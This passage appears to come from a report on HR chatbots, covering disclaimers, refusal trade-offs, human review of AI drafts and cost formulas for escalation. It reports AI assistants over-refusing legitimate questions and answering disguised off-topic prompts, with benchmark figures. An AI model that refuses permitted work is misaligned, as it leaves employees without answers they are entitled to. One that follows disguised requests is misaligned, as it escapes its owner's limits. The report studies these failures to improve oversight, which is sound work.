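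For benefit plans, Deborah Kenseth's case is a better guide. The court faulted her insurer for not telling her that its answer wasn't binding or how to get a binding one. A plan that used ChatGPT's standard disclaimer would be in much the same position, because that disclaimer covers neither point. A better disclaimer would be: "This answer doesn't bind the plan. For a decision that does, send this form before your treatment." Even that wouldn't excuse an ambiguous booklet or an untested assistant.

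Some duties don't depend on what the employee believed. A benefit plan can't escape its fiduciary duties by adding a disclaimer to a chat window, and employees can't waive their future FMLA rights. If the assistant's answer discourages an employee from taking leave, a line advising her to consult HR may be useful evidence that the employer didn't intend to discourage her, but it doesn't cancel her right to the leave.

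Blanchard and colleagues also conclude that disclosure offers limited protection. They point to courts that have punished lawyers for filing AI-invented citations. The judges cared whether the lawyers had checked, not whether anyone knew that AI makes mistakes. An employer that warns that its assistant may be wrong about leave but never tests those answers is in a comparable position, and the warning shows that it knew of the risk.

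### Refusing too much and too little

Blocking avoids some of these problems because the employee never sees the wrong answer. But the assistant can refuse a harmless question, as when a filter for toxic language stops an employee from asking how to report harassment. It can also answer a question that its owner told it not to answer. Stricter instructions usually reduce the second kind of error but make the first more common.

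Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured both. They gave AI models written instructions for 21 specialised assistants, including one for HR, a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions set out what each assistant should and shouldn't answer. Every assistant then received three sets of English questions:

- 50 questions within its job, which it should answer;
- 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, which it should refuse;
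- the same exam questions rewritten to look relevant, which it should also refuse.

A disguised question for an HR assistant might be a chemistry problem presented as part of a training quiz for new staff. The table shows the results for six commercial models, averaged across all 21 assistants.

| Model | Relevant questions answered | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
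| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Lei and colleagues combine the columns into one score by averaging the two refusal rates and taking the harmonic mean of that average and the first column. The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either number is low. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores, 97.5 and 97.1, but out of 10,000 relevant questions, Claude would have refused about 20 and Gemini about 520. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini also had similar scores, 79.9 and 77.1, but Flash-Lite answered most of the disguised questions, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the relevant questions. As with filters for sensitive topics, an employer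 should ask a vendor for both error rates.

The HR assistant was one of the easier ones to keep on topic, at least for some models. Llama-3.3, a downloadable model, refused 69% of disguised questions as the HR assistant, compared with an average of 4% across all the assistants. But after it had answered one disguised question in a conversation, it refused only 3% of later ones, and its refusal rate for undisguised questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. The four other downloadable models in this test also refused far fewer disguised questions after answering one. A separate filter that checks every message would be safer than relying on the model to keep following its instructions through a long conversation.

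The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each question that told the model to return to its original instructions. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of relevant ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, but the share of relevant questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%. An employer that tightens its assistant's instructions after an embarrassing answer could easily cause a similar drop without noticing, because people who are refused an answer have no wrong answer to complain about.

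Newer models have replaced those in the table, so the percentages are better evidence of how models fail than of how often current models fail. The test is also easier than an employer's real problem in one important way, because chemistry has nothing to do with HR, while the questions an employer may want to block are about HR. "How long must someone work here before taking FMLA leave?" and "Can I dismiss someone who insists on leave before 12 months?" share a subject and much of their wording. A model that refuses every chemistry question could still answer a manager's question about dismissal.

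### What people do after a refusal

When the assistant blocks a question, the employee still needs an answer. She can ask a colleague, give up, or try a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. There is little evidence on how often people do each. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on refusals, which found that refusal messages frustrate people but didn't look at whether people accepted advice afterwards.

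In the researchers' own experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group always received advice, while the other was told that the adviser would sometimes withhold it. The researchers chose at random when it did so and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from how people reacted to the withholding. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. Those who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

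If the same is true of HR questions, an assistant for benefits specialists could decline to answer fairly often without losing their trust. But most employees know little about leave law, and a refusal may make them less willing to believe the assistant when it later gives them a correct deadline.

An employee who asks a colleague instead may get a wrong answer, or one based on leave taken under different conditions. If the colleague is her supervisor, the conversation can also give the employer notice, and a deadline may pass before HR hears about it. If she gives up, the employer's statistics may even improve, because many organisations track a containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. That rate counts an employee who gives up after a refusal the same way as one who got a good answer.

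Because of the third route, an employee whose question is blocked can still get an answer from another AI. Graciela Dela Torre turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen her disability settlement, and people with less access to advice have more reason to do the same. The pregnant worker might learn more from a public chatbot, since Gemini's reply in DMEC's handout at least mentioned the PWFA. But a public chatbot doesn't have her start date or the company's accommodation procedure, and a consumer version may store what she types about her health. The employer also doesn't learn of the exchange, so it can't correct a mistake.

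A capable public chatbot doesn't guarantee a good result either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than a group using their usual resources. The models are now old, but part of the problem came from the exchange between person and model. An employee who leaves out her start date, or doesn't mention that she could keep working from home, could have the same trouble with a newer model.

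### A refusal that helps

A refusal can withhold the risky part of an answer and still tell the employee what to do. Here are four replies to the pregnant worker, from the least helpful to the most:

| Reply | What she still lacks |
|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Everything, including any sign that someone else can help |
| "Please contact a representative for further support." | A name or number, a deadline, and a reason to think that calling is worthwhile |
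| "I can't tell you whether you qualify, because more than one law may apply. Please don't resign. Call the leave team on extension 4410 today or on the next working day, and ask about time off as a pregnancy accommodation." | An explanation of her options, and any guarantee that HR will hear from her if she doesn't call |
| An approved answer on the routes to leave, with the same contact and deadline, and a case that the assistant opens for her | A decision on her own situation, which HR has to make |

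The second reply is Microsoft's starter text. Someone in HR could write the third in perhaps ten minutes, without better software. It gives the employee a contact, a deadline and a next step, and the deadline matches the FMLA rule that she should give notice as soon as practicable. It also names the accommodation, so she can ask for it without already knowing about it. But it still depends on her making a phone call while she is frightened and perhaps in a hospital bed.

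The approved answer is better for her because it explains why she may still have options despite being short of 12 months. But unlike the refusals, an approved answer that is outdated or doesn't fit the question could mislead everyone who receives it, so someone has to be responsible for each one and check it when the law or the policy changes. If HR has never considered a question, there will be no approved answer, and the third kind of reply is the best the assistant can do without a person.

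Managers need a different message. If a manager asks whether to dismiss an employee who wants leave and the assistant only refuses to answer, he is still free to go ahead or to ask Copilot. The assistant can at least tell him to wait: "Please don't dismiss or discipline anyone over this until an employment specialist has replied." He can ignore that, but he can't later say that the assistant gave him no reason to stop.

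In October 2026 Mamdani's administration in New York City proposed a similar rule for businesses that serve customers. Companies would have to disclose when they use automated customer service and let people talk to a person instead. The systems would also have to help within a reasonable time and stop sending people back to menus that don't answer their questions (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The proposal concerns customers, not employees asking about leave, but an employer could apply the same test to its own assistant. Someone in HR could type in a blocked question and follow the instructions to see whether they lead to a person who answers.

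## What does human review cost, and does it catch wrong answers?

Even when a question reaches HR quickly, the reviewer's time costs money, and the reviewer can approve a wrong answer or introduce an error into a right one. Organisations that use human review have published figures on speed and savings but very little on missed errors. Researchers have measured missed errors by planting wrong answers and counting how many of them people catch.

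### Caddy: from ten minutes to four

Before Citizens Advice had Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult case messaged a supervisor, who worked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. With Caddy, the supervisor starts from an AI draft. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead, according to *Introducing Caddy*.

The evidence comes from a randomised trial and a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, which appear to be the same exercise. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used Caddy on more than 1,000 calls while a control group worked without it. Supervisors passed on 80% of Caddy's drafts without revision, and the time to get a reply fell from ten minutes to about four. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice,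 and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. A news story carried by More Radio gives a different measure, the length of the whole call with the client, which fell from eight minutes to four.

This kind of review takes fairly little time. A thousand questions would take supervisors at most about 67 hours, and probably much less, because the four minutes per question also include drafting and waiting. But the trial compared Caddy with advisers who had no AI, and no group received AI drafts that a supervisor hadn't checked. The trial therefore shows that drafts speed up supervision, but it didn't measure how much the supervisors' checks improved the answers.

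To know whether supervisors catch wrong answers, someone would have to count the wrong answers they approved. Neither Citizens Advice nor the government appears to have published such a count. Stanford Law School reports that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten, based on supervisors approving 80% of them. But an 80% approval rate doesn't show how many errors supervisors missed. Suppose 150 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and supervisors approved 800. They might have stopped all 150, along with 50 correct drafts. Or they might have stopped only 75 of the wrong ones, leaving about 9% of the approved answers wrong. A second expert could check a sample of approved answers to estimate how many are wrong.

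According to *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, the government team behind Caddy tests the accuracy of its tools' output at an early stage, but testing drafts doesn't show how accurate the supervisor-approved answers are. The advisers' confidence doesn't show this either, since they asked Caddy because they didn't know the answer.

Citizens Advice looked into the Caddy drafts that supervisors didn't approve. Caddy could search only two websites, which had little on specialised welfare and debt cases, and it handled vague questions poorly. Letting it search more sources and ask a follow-up when a question is vague would reduce both errors and supervisors' work.

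Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list. In March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor's check "vital", though the charity was already planning to relax it (SCVO's *Building Caddy*). *Building better frontline services*, a more recent government page, describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", so some answers probably now reach advisers without a supervisor's check. The page also gives a 90% approval rating, but this reflects only the advisers' opinion of the tool.

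### When a draft saves no time

An AI draft saves time only if checking it is quicker than writing the answer. The software agency dxw tried out AI with staff at England's education department and concluded that the AI doesn't help with simple questions that staff can answer correctly from memory (*Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, 2026).

Checking is quickest when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, uses AI to draft letters that confirm what an adviser has told a client. In two pilots with more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing, according to the charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*. By contrast, an HR officer checking a draft reply to the pregnant worker has never spoken to her and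 has to look up her hire date first.

Magesh and colleagues describe a more careful test run by Colorado's unemployment office. Before deciding a claim, the office's staff send the worker and the former employer questions about why the job ended. Eight staff members wrote such questions for 200 old claims, using an AI tool every other week. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions. Quality reviewers then compared the results without knowing which involved AI.

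The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. It helped staff finish simple cases faster, but in complex cases they spent the time saved on editing. All eight still rated the tool useful, and half believed it saved time, so an employer that relied only on their opinions could have bought a tool with no clear overall benefit.

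The result may be too pessimistic for a busy office. The participants had no backlog to clear, and even without AI they wrote better questions than the office had originally sent on those claims. Reviewers tended to prefer the tool's unedited questions to the office's original ones, by 54% to 31%, though they made only 90 comparisons. The study used a small model, now old, because the claims data couldn't leave the state's own systems.

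### IBM closes the phone line

IBM has gone furthest in replacing HR staff with an assistant, AskHR. The figures are IBM's own, and it sells the software behind AskHR. In 2018 it shut the HR phone line and email address for all 350,000 employees and withdrew the HR partners who had advised first-line managers in person. HR's net promoter score, the percentage of people who would recommend a service minus the percentage who would advise others against it, fell from +19 to -35. LaMoreaux, IBM's head of HR, writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that the score was only beginning to recover 18 months later and now stands at +74.

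That recovery is weak evidence that employees don't need human help. IBM's 2026 account, *AskHR*, calls the same numbers a customer satisfaction score and attributes the rise to automation of repeated tasks, generative AI, and changes that let managers reach a live expert faster. So at least part of the improvement came from better access to people. IBM also says it would now run pilots first and make changes gradually.

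IBM's HR savings are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them came from AskHR. IBM reports that HR's operating costs fell by 40% over four years and writes that AskHR "helped contribute" to the cut. Support tickets have fallen by 75% since 2016, and AskHR handles 94% of common questions without passing them to a person.

The containment rate doesn't measure accuracy. The pregnant worker's conversation could end in any of three ways and count as contained, because she never reaches a person. The assistant might explain that she can ask for time off as an accommodation, which satisfies her. It might tell her only about the 12-month rule, so she closes the window and starts looking for another job. Or it might keep misunderstanding her until she gives up. If the assistant opened an accommodation case, as it should, the containment rate would go down. An HR department that rewards its managers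 for high containment therefore gives them a reason to loosen the filters or hide the phone number.

The 94% also covers only common questions, while unusual combinations of facts produce many of the serious errors. A more informative check would be to have an expert grade a random sample of contained conversations and to count how many employees asked about the same subject again within two weeks.

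IBM was more cautious with benefits questions, whose answers LaMoreaux describes as "either right or wrong". IBM found in a 90-day pilot inside HR that generative AI suited some of these questions, while others were fit only for older chatbots, which don't compose their own answers. This is close to using approved answers for the questions where wording matters most.

*Introducing the Employee Self-Service Agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Hitz, 2024) reports that Microsoft's own employees were 25% more likely to get an accurate response with the agent than with existing systems, and 49% less likely to create a support ticket. It doesn't give the original accuracy rate, which could have risen from 60% to 75% or from 76% to 95%. The second case would leave far fewer wrong answers for reviewers to catch. The drop in tickets has the same weakness as containment.

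### How many errors reviewers miss

Doubts about human oversight are much older than chatbots. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites several classic critiques. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, while they lose the skills they would need to step in. Madeleine Elish later described "moral crumple zones", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms give false reassurance, because people mostly can't perform that oversight.

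Recent experiments put numbers on the problem. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Participants saw the company's table next to each figure and marked the figure correct or incorrect. How many errors they caught depended on the type:

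- When the figure was misspelt or invented, for example with two digits swapped, they caught 82%.
- When it was a real number from the wrong year or category, they caught about 77%.
- When it broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught 31%.

Participants missed the last group of errors even though the rules at the bottom of every screen gave them everything they needed to find them. They also made the opposite mistake with one correct figure, which only 21% accepted. Seeing why it was correct took some specialist knowledge.

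An HR assistant makes all these kinds of error. A wrong date is easy to see when the record is next to it. A reply to the pregnant worker that applies the 12-month rule correctly but omits the PWFA is more like the third kind, because nothing on the page looks wrong. If 100 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, 18 would reach employees if reviewers caught 82% of the errors, and 69 would if they caught 31%. Rates from emissions tables won't carry over exactly to employment law, but reviewers there probably also catch visible errors more often than errors of reasoning.

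In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers, whose work is much closer to HR. They help people apply for public benefits at non-profits in Los Angeles and had an average of four years' experience. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set each caseworker's chatbot anywhere from 53% to 100% accurate.

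Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy to 70%, but wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, while those who saw the wrong suggestion got only about one in five right. The drop was largest on easy questions. The control group got about three-quarters of those right, and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would have got right alone. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero.

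In the same experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate scored 76%, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion. If HR reviewers replaced an accurate assistant's drafts with their own judgement in the same way, review would make the answers less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the result shows what to expect from reviewers who work from memory, and those who check sources may do better. The suggestions also saved almost no time, with a median of 37 seconds per question against 38 without them.

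Some errors can't be seen in any single answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés, see an AI's recommendations and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers had matched the main candidates' qualifications and varied which race the AI favoured. With no recommendations, or balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. They followed even the most biased recommendations about as closely as the others, HR Dive reports.

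No participant approved an obviously wrong candidate, because every choice was defensible by itself. Reviewers reading one draft at a time would find it equally hard to catch an assistant that discouraged leave a little more often for warehouse staff than for office staff. An employer can find that kind of error only by comparing many answers. Reviewers may also share the assistant's bias, as the HR professionals in *HireWatch* did when a company policy pushed them towards unlawful interview questions.

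### Do experts do better?

Some evidence suggests that these experiments make reviewers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares earlier studies and finds that nine showed automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did something like their real job.

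Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's. Wrong AI advice caused errors in 9.0% of the public's responses and 3.9% of the cadets'. However, cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and the experiment didn't count errors people miss because the AI leaves something out, which are the errors the pregnant worker has most reason to fear. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compares gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched alone, when AI matched candidates to jobs, and when the two worked together. Bogers concludes that human oversight is important for reducing bias.

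An HR specialist with the employee's file open would therefore probably catch more wrong answers than an online worker reading emissions tables. But Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers were professionals answering questions from their own field, and those with more years in the job did only slightly better. An employer controls the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with all three.

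### Getting reviewers to look

Reviewers catch more errors when they open the source, and they open it less when they think the assistant is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with simulated reviews of client briefs, apparently done by AI models instead of people, so the numbers are only suggestive. In one condition, 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure but the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, and in 29 of 40 reviews the reviewer looked nothing up. When the instructions gave the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they reached a line that exposed it, and the 16 errors that got through were all in reviews that never reached one.

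Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft. But a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, and under the instructions each one counted as 600 minutes of later work, so the average loss was 135 minutes per brief. Skipping would have saved time overall only if an error led to less than about 95 minutes of later work. An employer that announces that its assistant is "97% accurate" may discourage its reviewers from checking, especially if that rate comes from easy questions. It would do better to give them the error rate for the type of question they are reviewing.

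The source should also be easy to reach. The chatbot that Nava, a public benefit company, built for Los Angeles caseworkers puts quotations from official pages beside its summary. The AI doesn't alter the quotations, so a caseworker can check the summary against them (Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025)). This works well for catching a misquoted rule but, like the links that employees see, less well for catching an omission. For the pregnant worker, the reviewer's screen should also show her hire date, her expected leave date, and a reminder to check whether another law might entitle her to time off.

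Reviewers need enough time to catch errors. After adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, Beck and colleagues found that participants who spent longer missed fewer errors. These participants also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

The effort required mattered more. Half of the participants had to correct each figure they marked wrong, and this made them mark fewer. A reviewer who has to rewrite every draft she rejects has the same reason to let a doubtful one pass. Caddy's thumbs-down button is better in this respect because a supervisor can reject a draft with one click. An HR department could also have a second person write the replacement.

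In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but they also raised more false alarms. An employer that picks its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers must know they may overrule the system, and that doing so should not hurt their careers. This is hard to ensure if HR measures its staff by cases closed per hour, because a reviewer who stops to check payroll will look less productive than one who approves everything. The book also recommends training reviewers on examples that are known to be wrong. Employers can use the same kind of examples to measure how often reviewers catch wrong answers, which is the most useful measurement they can make.

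### Planting errors in the queue

An employer can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong answers by mixing drafts it knows are wrong with the real ones. Someone who knows the law writes perhaps 50 of these drafts, copying mistakes the assistant really makes, and the software adds a few to the queue each week. If a reviewer approves one, the software has to stop it before it reaches an employee.

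Suppose reviewers catch 35 of the 50 planted errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. Planting 200 would narrow that range to about 64% to 76%, but 50 are enough to tell a careful team from one that approves everything. The results should be broken down by type of error, because a team that catches every wrong date but never notices a missing law could still have a good overall rate. Some planted drafts should be correct but look odd, to show how often reviewers make good answers worse.

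Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. People searching for something, such as a weapon in airport luggage, tend to miss it more often when it is rare. As an assistant improves, its reviewers see fewer wrong drafts and may get worse at noticing them. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which drafts contain them. Managers should use the scores to fix the process. If they use the scores to punish people, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting everything doubtful.

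### Loosening review in stages

Once an employer knows its catch rate, it can decide when to review less, and it can cut back in stages. For each type of question, the first 150 drafts might need a reviewer's approval before release. Reviewers might then check the next 500 answers after release, and after that read only a weekly sample.

If a share *q* of drafts is wrong, the chance that all *n* drafts in such a first stage are right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3 divided by *q*. After 150 drafts without an error, for example, an employer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* recommends this many clean checks before anyone drops review for a type of task. A run of 100 clean drafts would suggest an error rate below 3%, which may be good enough for questions about the dental plan but wouldn't be for a refusal of medical leave.

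The formula assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only some, the employer needs more clean drafts, because some of the "clean" ones are wrong. Dividing by the catch rate corrects for this:

| Highest error rate the employer will accept | Clean drafts needed if reviewers catch every error | If they catch 70% | If they catch 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 86 | 194 |
| 2% | 150 | 214 | 484 |
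| 1% | 300 | 429 | 968 |

The drafts also have to be reasonably different from one another. Three hundred near-identical answers about the dental plan are weak evidence about other questions, so each type of question needs its own count. A rare type, such as leave for someone just short of 12 months' service, may never reach the required number and should stay under full review. Harassment reports and other messages that need a person should also stay under full review, however accurate the assistant is.

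When the model or the law changes, the affected questions should go back to the first stage. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a similar approach with three operating modes, called shadow, trial and production. In shadow mode, the assistant drafts answers that stay within the team, so an employer can compare a new model's answers with its reviewers' replies before any employee relies on them.

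Under CHAP, the software would also record which words a reviewer changed, why, and under what label. In most organisations, the reason for a change is lost once the reviewer sends the corrected draft. Suppose HR reviewers add a paragraph about pregnancy accommodations to five drafts in a month and label each change "missing law". Anyone who looks at the labels can see that the assistant keeps failing to find the accommodation procedure. HR can then correct the handbook page or write an approved answer, so the next employee who asks gets the right information without waiting for a reviewer.

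CHAP has working software, but no trial has shown that it reduces wrong answers. A reviewer's wrong correction to a draft harms one employee, but if it is added to a library of approved answers, it misleads everyone who asks that question. Someone other than the reviewer should check each correction against the law before it goes into the library.

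## When is it worth sending an answer to a person?

Whether an employer should pay someone to check an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much an error would cost and how much the check costs. An employer with rough figures for all three can easily calculate the break-even point, but reliable figures are much harder to get.

### The break-even point

The calculation uses four quantities:

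- *p* is the chance that the assistant's answer is right.
- *W* is the average cost of a wrong answer.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing one answer, including any harm from the delay.
- *q* is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer notices and corrects.

If the assistant displays its answer, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. With review, the employer pays *R* every time and still bears the cost of the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*W*. Review therefore prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*qW* at a price of *R*. It is the cheaper choice when

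*p* < 1 − *R*/(*qW*).

With a perfect reviewer, *q* is 1 and the threshold is 1 − *R*/*W*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost, provided the system's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, credit cost-based thresholds to Chow in 1970 and Elkan in 2001.

### Three questions with prices

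The costs in this table are illustrative, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of review | Escalate if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When is payday this month?" | $20 | $15 | Never escalate |
| "Can I carry unused holiday into next year?" | $500 | $15 | Below about 96% |
| The pregnant worker's message | $50,000 | $60 | Below about 99.8% |

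The $15 cost of a review covers six minutes of a specialist's time ($12.50, including overheads) and the delay ($2.50). Reviewing the payday answer for one employee isn't worth that, because even if the answer were certain to be wrong, review would prevent an average loss of only $14. But if 1,000 people are going to ask, someone can check the date once and reuse the approved answer, which costs 1.5 cents per person.

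Suppose the assistant answers the holiday question correctly 90% of the time. Displaying the answer costs an average of $50, and reviewing it costs $30. At 98% accuracy, displaying it costs $10 and reviewing it costs $18, so review is no longer worth the cost.

The $50,000 is roughly the $40,000 FMLA award in the earlier dismissal example plus some legal fees. At 90% accuracy, showing the pregnant worker the answer without review would cost an average of $5,000, and having it reviewed would cost $1,560, including $1,500 from errors the reviewer misses. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% would save another $1,000 per message, while halving the review time would save about $30. For questions like hers, an employer should therefore give priority to finding reviewers who catch more errors over finding ones who work faster.

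No employer could show that its assistant is right 99.8% of the time on such messages. That would take at least 1,750 correct drafts in a row, far more than there will be for such a rare question. In practice, a threshold this high means that a person should always check the draft.

### How much depends on guesses

A wrong answer to the pregnant worker won't usually end in an unlawful dismissal and a successful claim, so *W* should be the average over all wrong answers, including those that do no harm. If one in 50 leads to a $50,000 loss and the rest cost nothing, *W* is $1,000. The next table shows how the threshold changes with *W* and the catch rate. The lowest catch rate, 31%, is the one Beck and colleagues measured for figures that broke a rule without looking wrong.

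| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | 31% caught | 70% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday carry-over (review costs $15) | $100 | 52% | 79% | 83% |
| | $500 | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| | $2,000 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Pregnant worker (review costs $60) | $1,000 | 81% | 91% | 93% |
| | $5,000 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| | $50,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the decision on the holiday question depends on the estimate of *W*, the cost of a wrong answer. The employer should display the answer if *W* is $100 and review it if *W* is $500. The decision on the pregnant worker's message is less sensitive to *W*. Rearranging the formula gives a break-even cost of *R*/(*q*(1 − *p*)), which is $857 for her message with a 70% catch rate. The employer only needs to judge whether a wrong answer costs more than $857 on average, so it doesn't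 have to choose between estimates of $5,000 and $50,000.

A low catch rate lowers the threshold because review does little good when reviewers miss most errors. An employer with careless reviewers would usually do better to raise the catch rate than to use it as an excuse to review less.

Reviewers also spoil some right answers. If they spoil a share *s* of them, the threshold becomes (*q* − *R*/*W*)/(*q* + *s*). Even an *s* of 2% lowers the pregnant worker's threshold from 99.8% to 97%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a related rule for an AI agent that can hand its task to a stronger model, which then works out its own answer. The agent should hand over the task when its chance of being right is below the stronger model's chance minus *R*/*W*. The same rule applies to an HR officer who ignores the draft and answers from memory. If she is right 90% of the time,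 she shouldn't replace answers that the assistant gets right 95% of the time, however serious an error would be.

### When to disclaim or block instead

The same algebra applies to a disclaimer. Suppose it leads employees to catch a share *d* of wrong answers, and *D* is the loss from time spent checking and from right answers they wrongly distrust. The disclaimer is better than plain display when *p* is below 1 − *D*/(*dW*). Review is better than the disclaimer when *p* is below 1 − (*R* − *D*)/((*q* − *d*)*W*).

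For the holiday question with *D* at $2, if a general warning helps employees catch 10% of errors, it is the best choice only when the assistant's accuracy is between 95.7% and 96%, a range too narrow to be useful. If a specific warning, such as "Part-time staff have a different limit", helps them catch 30%, the range widens to between 93.5% and 98.7%. A warning that doesn't help employees catch any errors is never the best choice. ChatGPT's standard warning may be one of these, as it made no detectable difference in two experiments.

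Blocking an answer is better than displaying it when *p* is below 1 − *B*/*W*, where *B* is the harm done by leaving the employee without an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule. With a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 85% likely to be right. Those scores are appropriate if having no answer does 15% as much harm as having a wrong one.

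In HR, the harm of blocking an answer (*B*) as a proportion of the harm of a wrong answer (*W*) varies widely. A manager who wants to know whether he can dismiss someone loses little by waiting a day, so the assistant should block its answer unless it is almost certain to be right. A pregnant worker asking about leave might give up on it after either a bare refusal or a wrong answer, so the refusal might do nearly as much harm. *B* is then close to *W*, the confidence threshold for answering is close to zero, and blocking prevents almost no harm.

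Models can also decline to answer at a confidence level that nobody at the employer chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and gradually more often as its confidence fell. That threshold would suit an employer only if leaving a question unanswered were about a quarter as bad as answering it wrongly.

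### When reviewers are busy

The more questions go to a reviewer, the longer people wait for a reply on average. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 questions an hour, and questions arrive at random. In the simplest queue model, the average time from a question's arrival to its reply is 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours.

| Questions arriving per hour | Average time to a reply |
|---|---|
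| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |

If a reviewer receives 9.5 questions an hour instead of 8, their work increases by less than a fifth, but the delay quadruples. At 10 an hour, the queue grows without limit because the reviewer can never make up the time spent waiting for questions.

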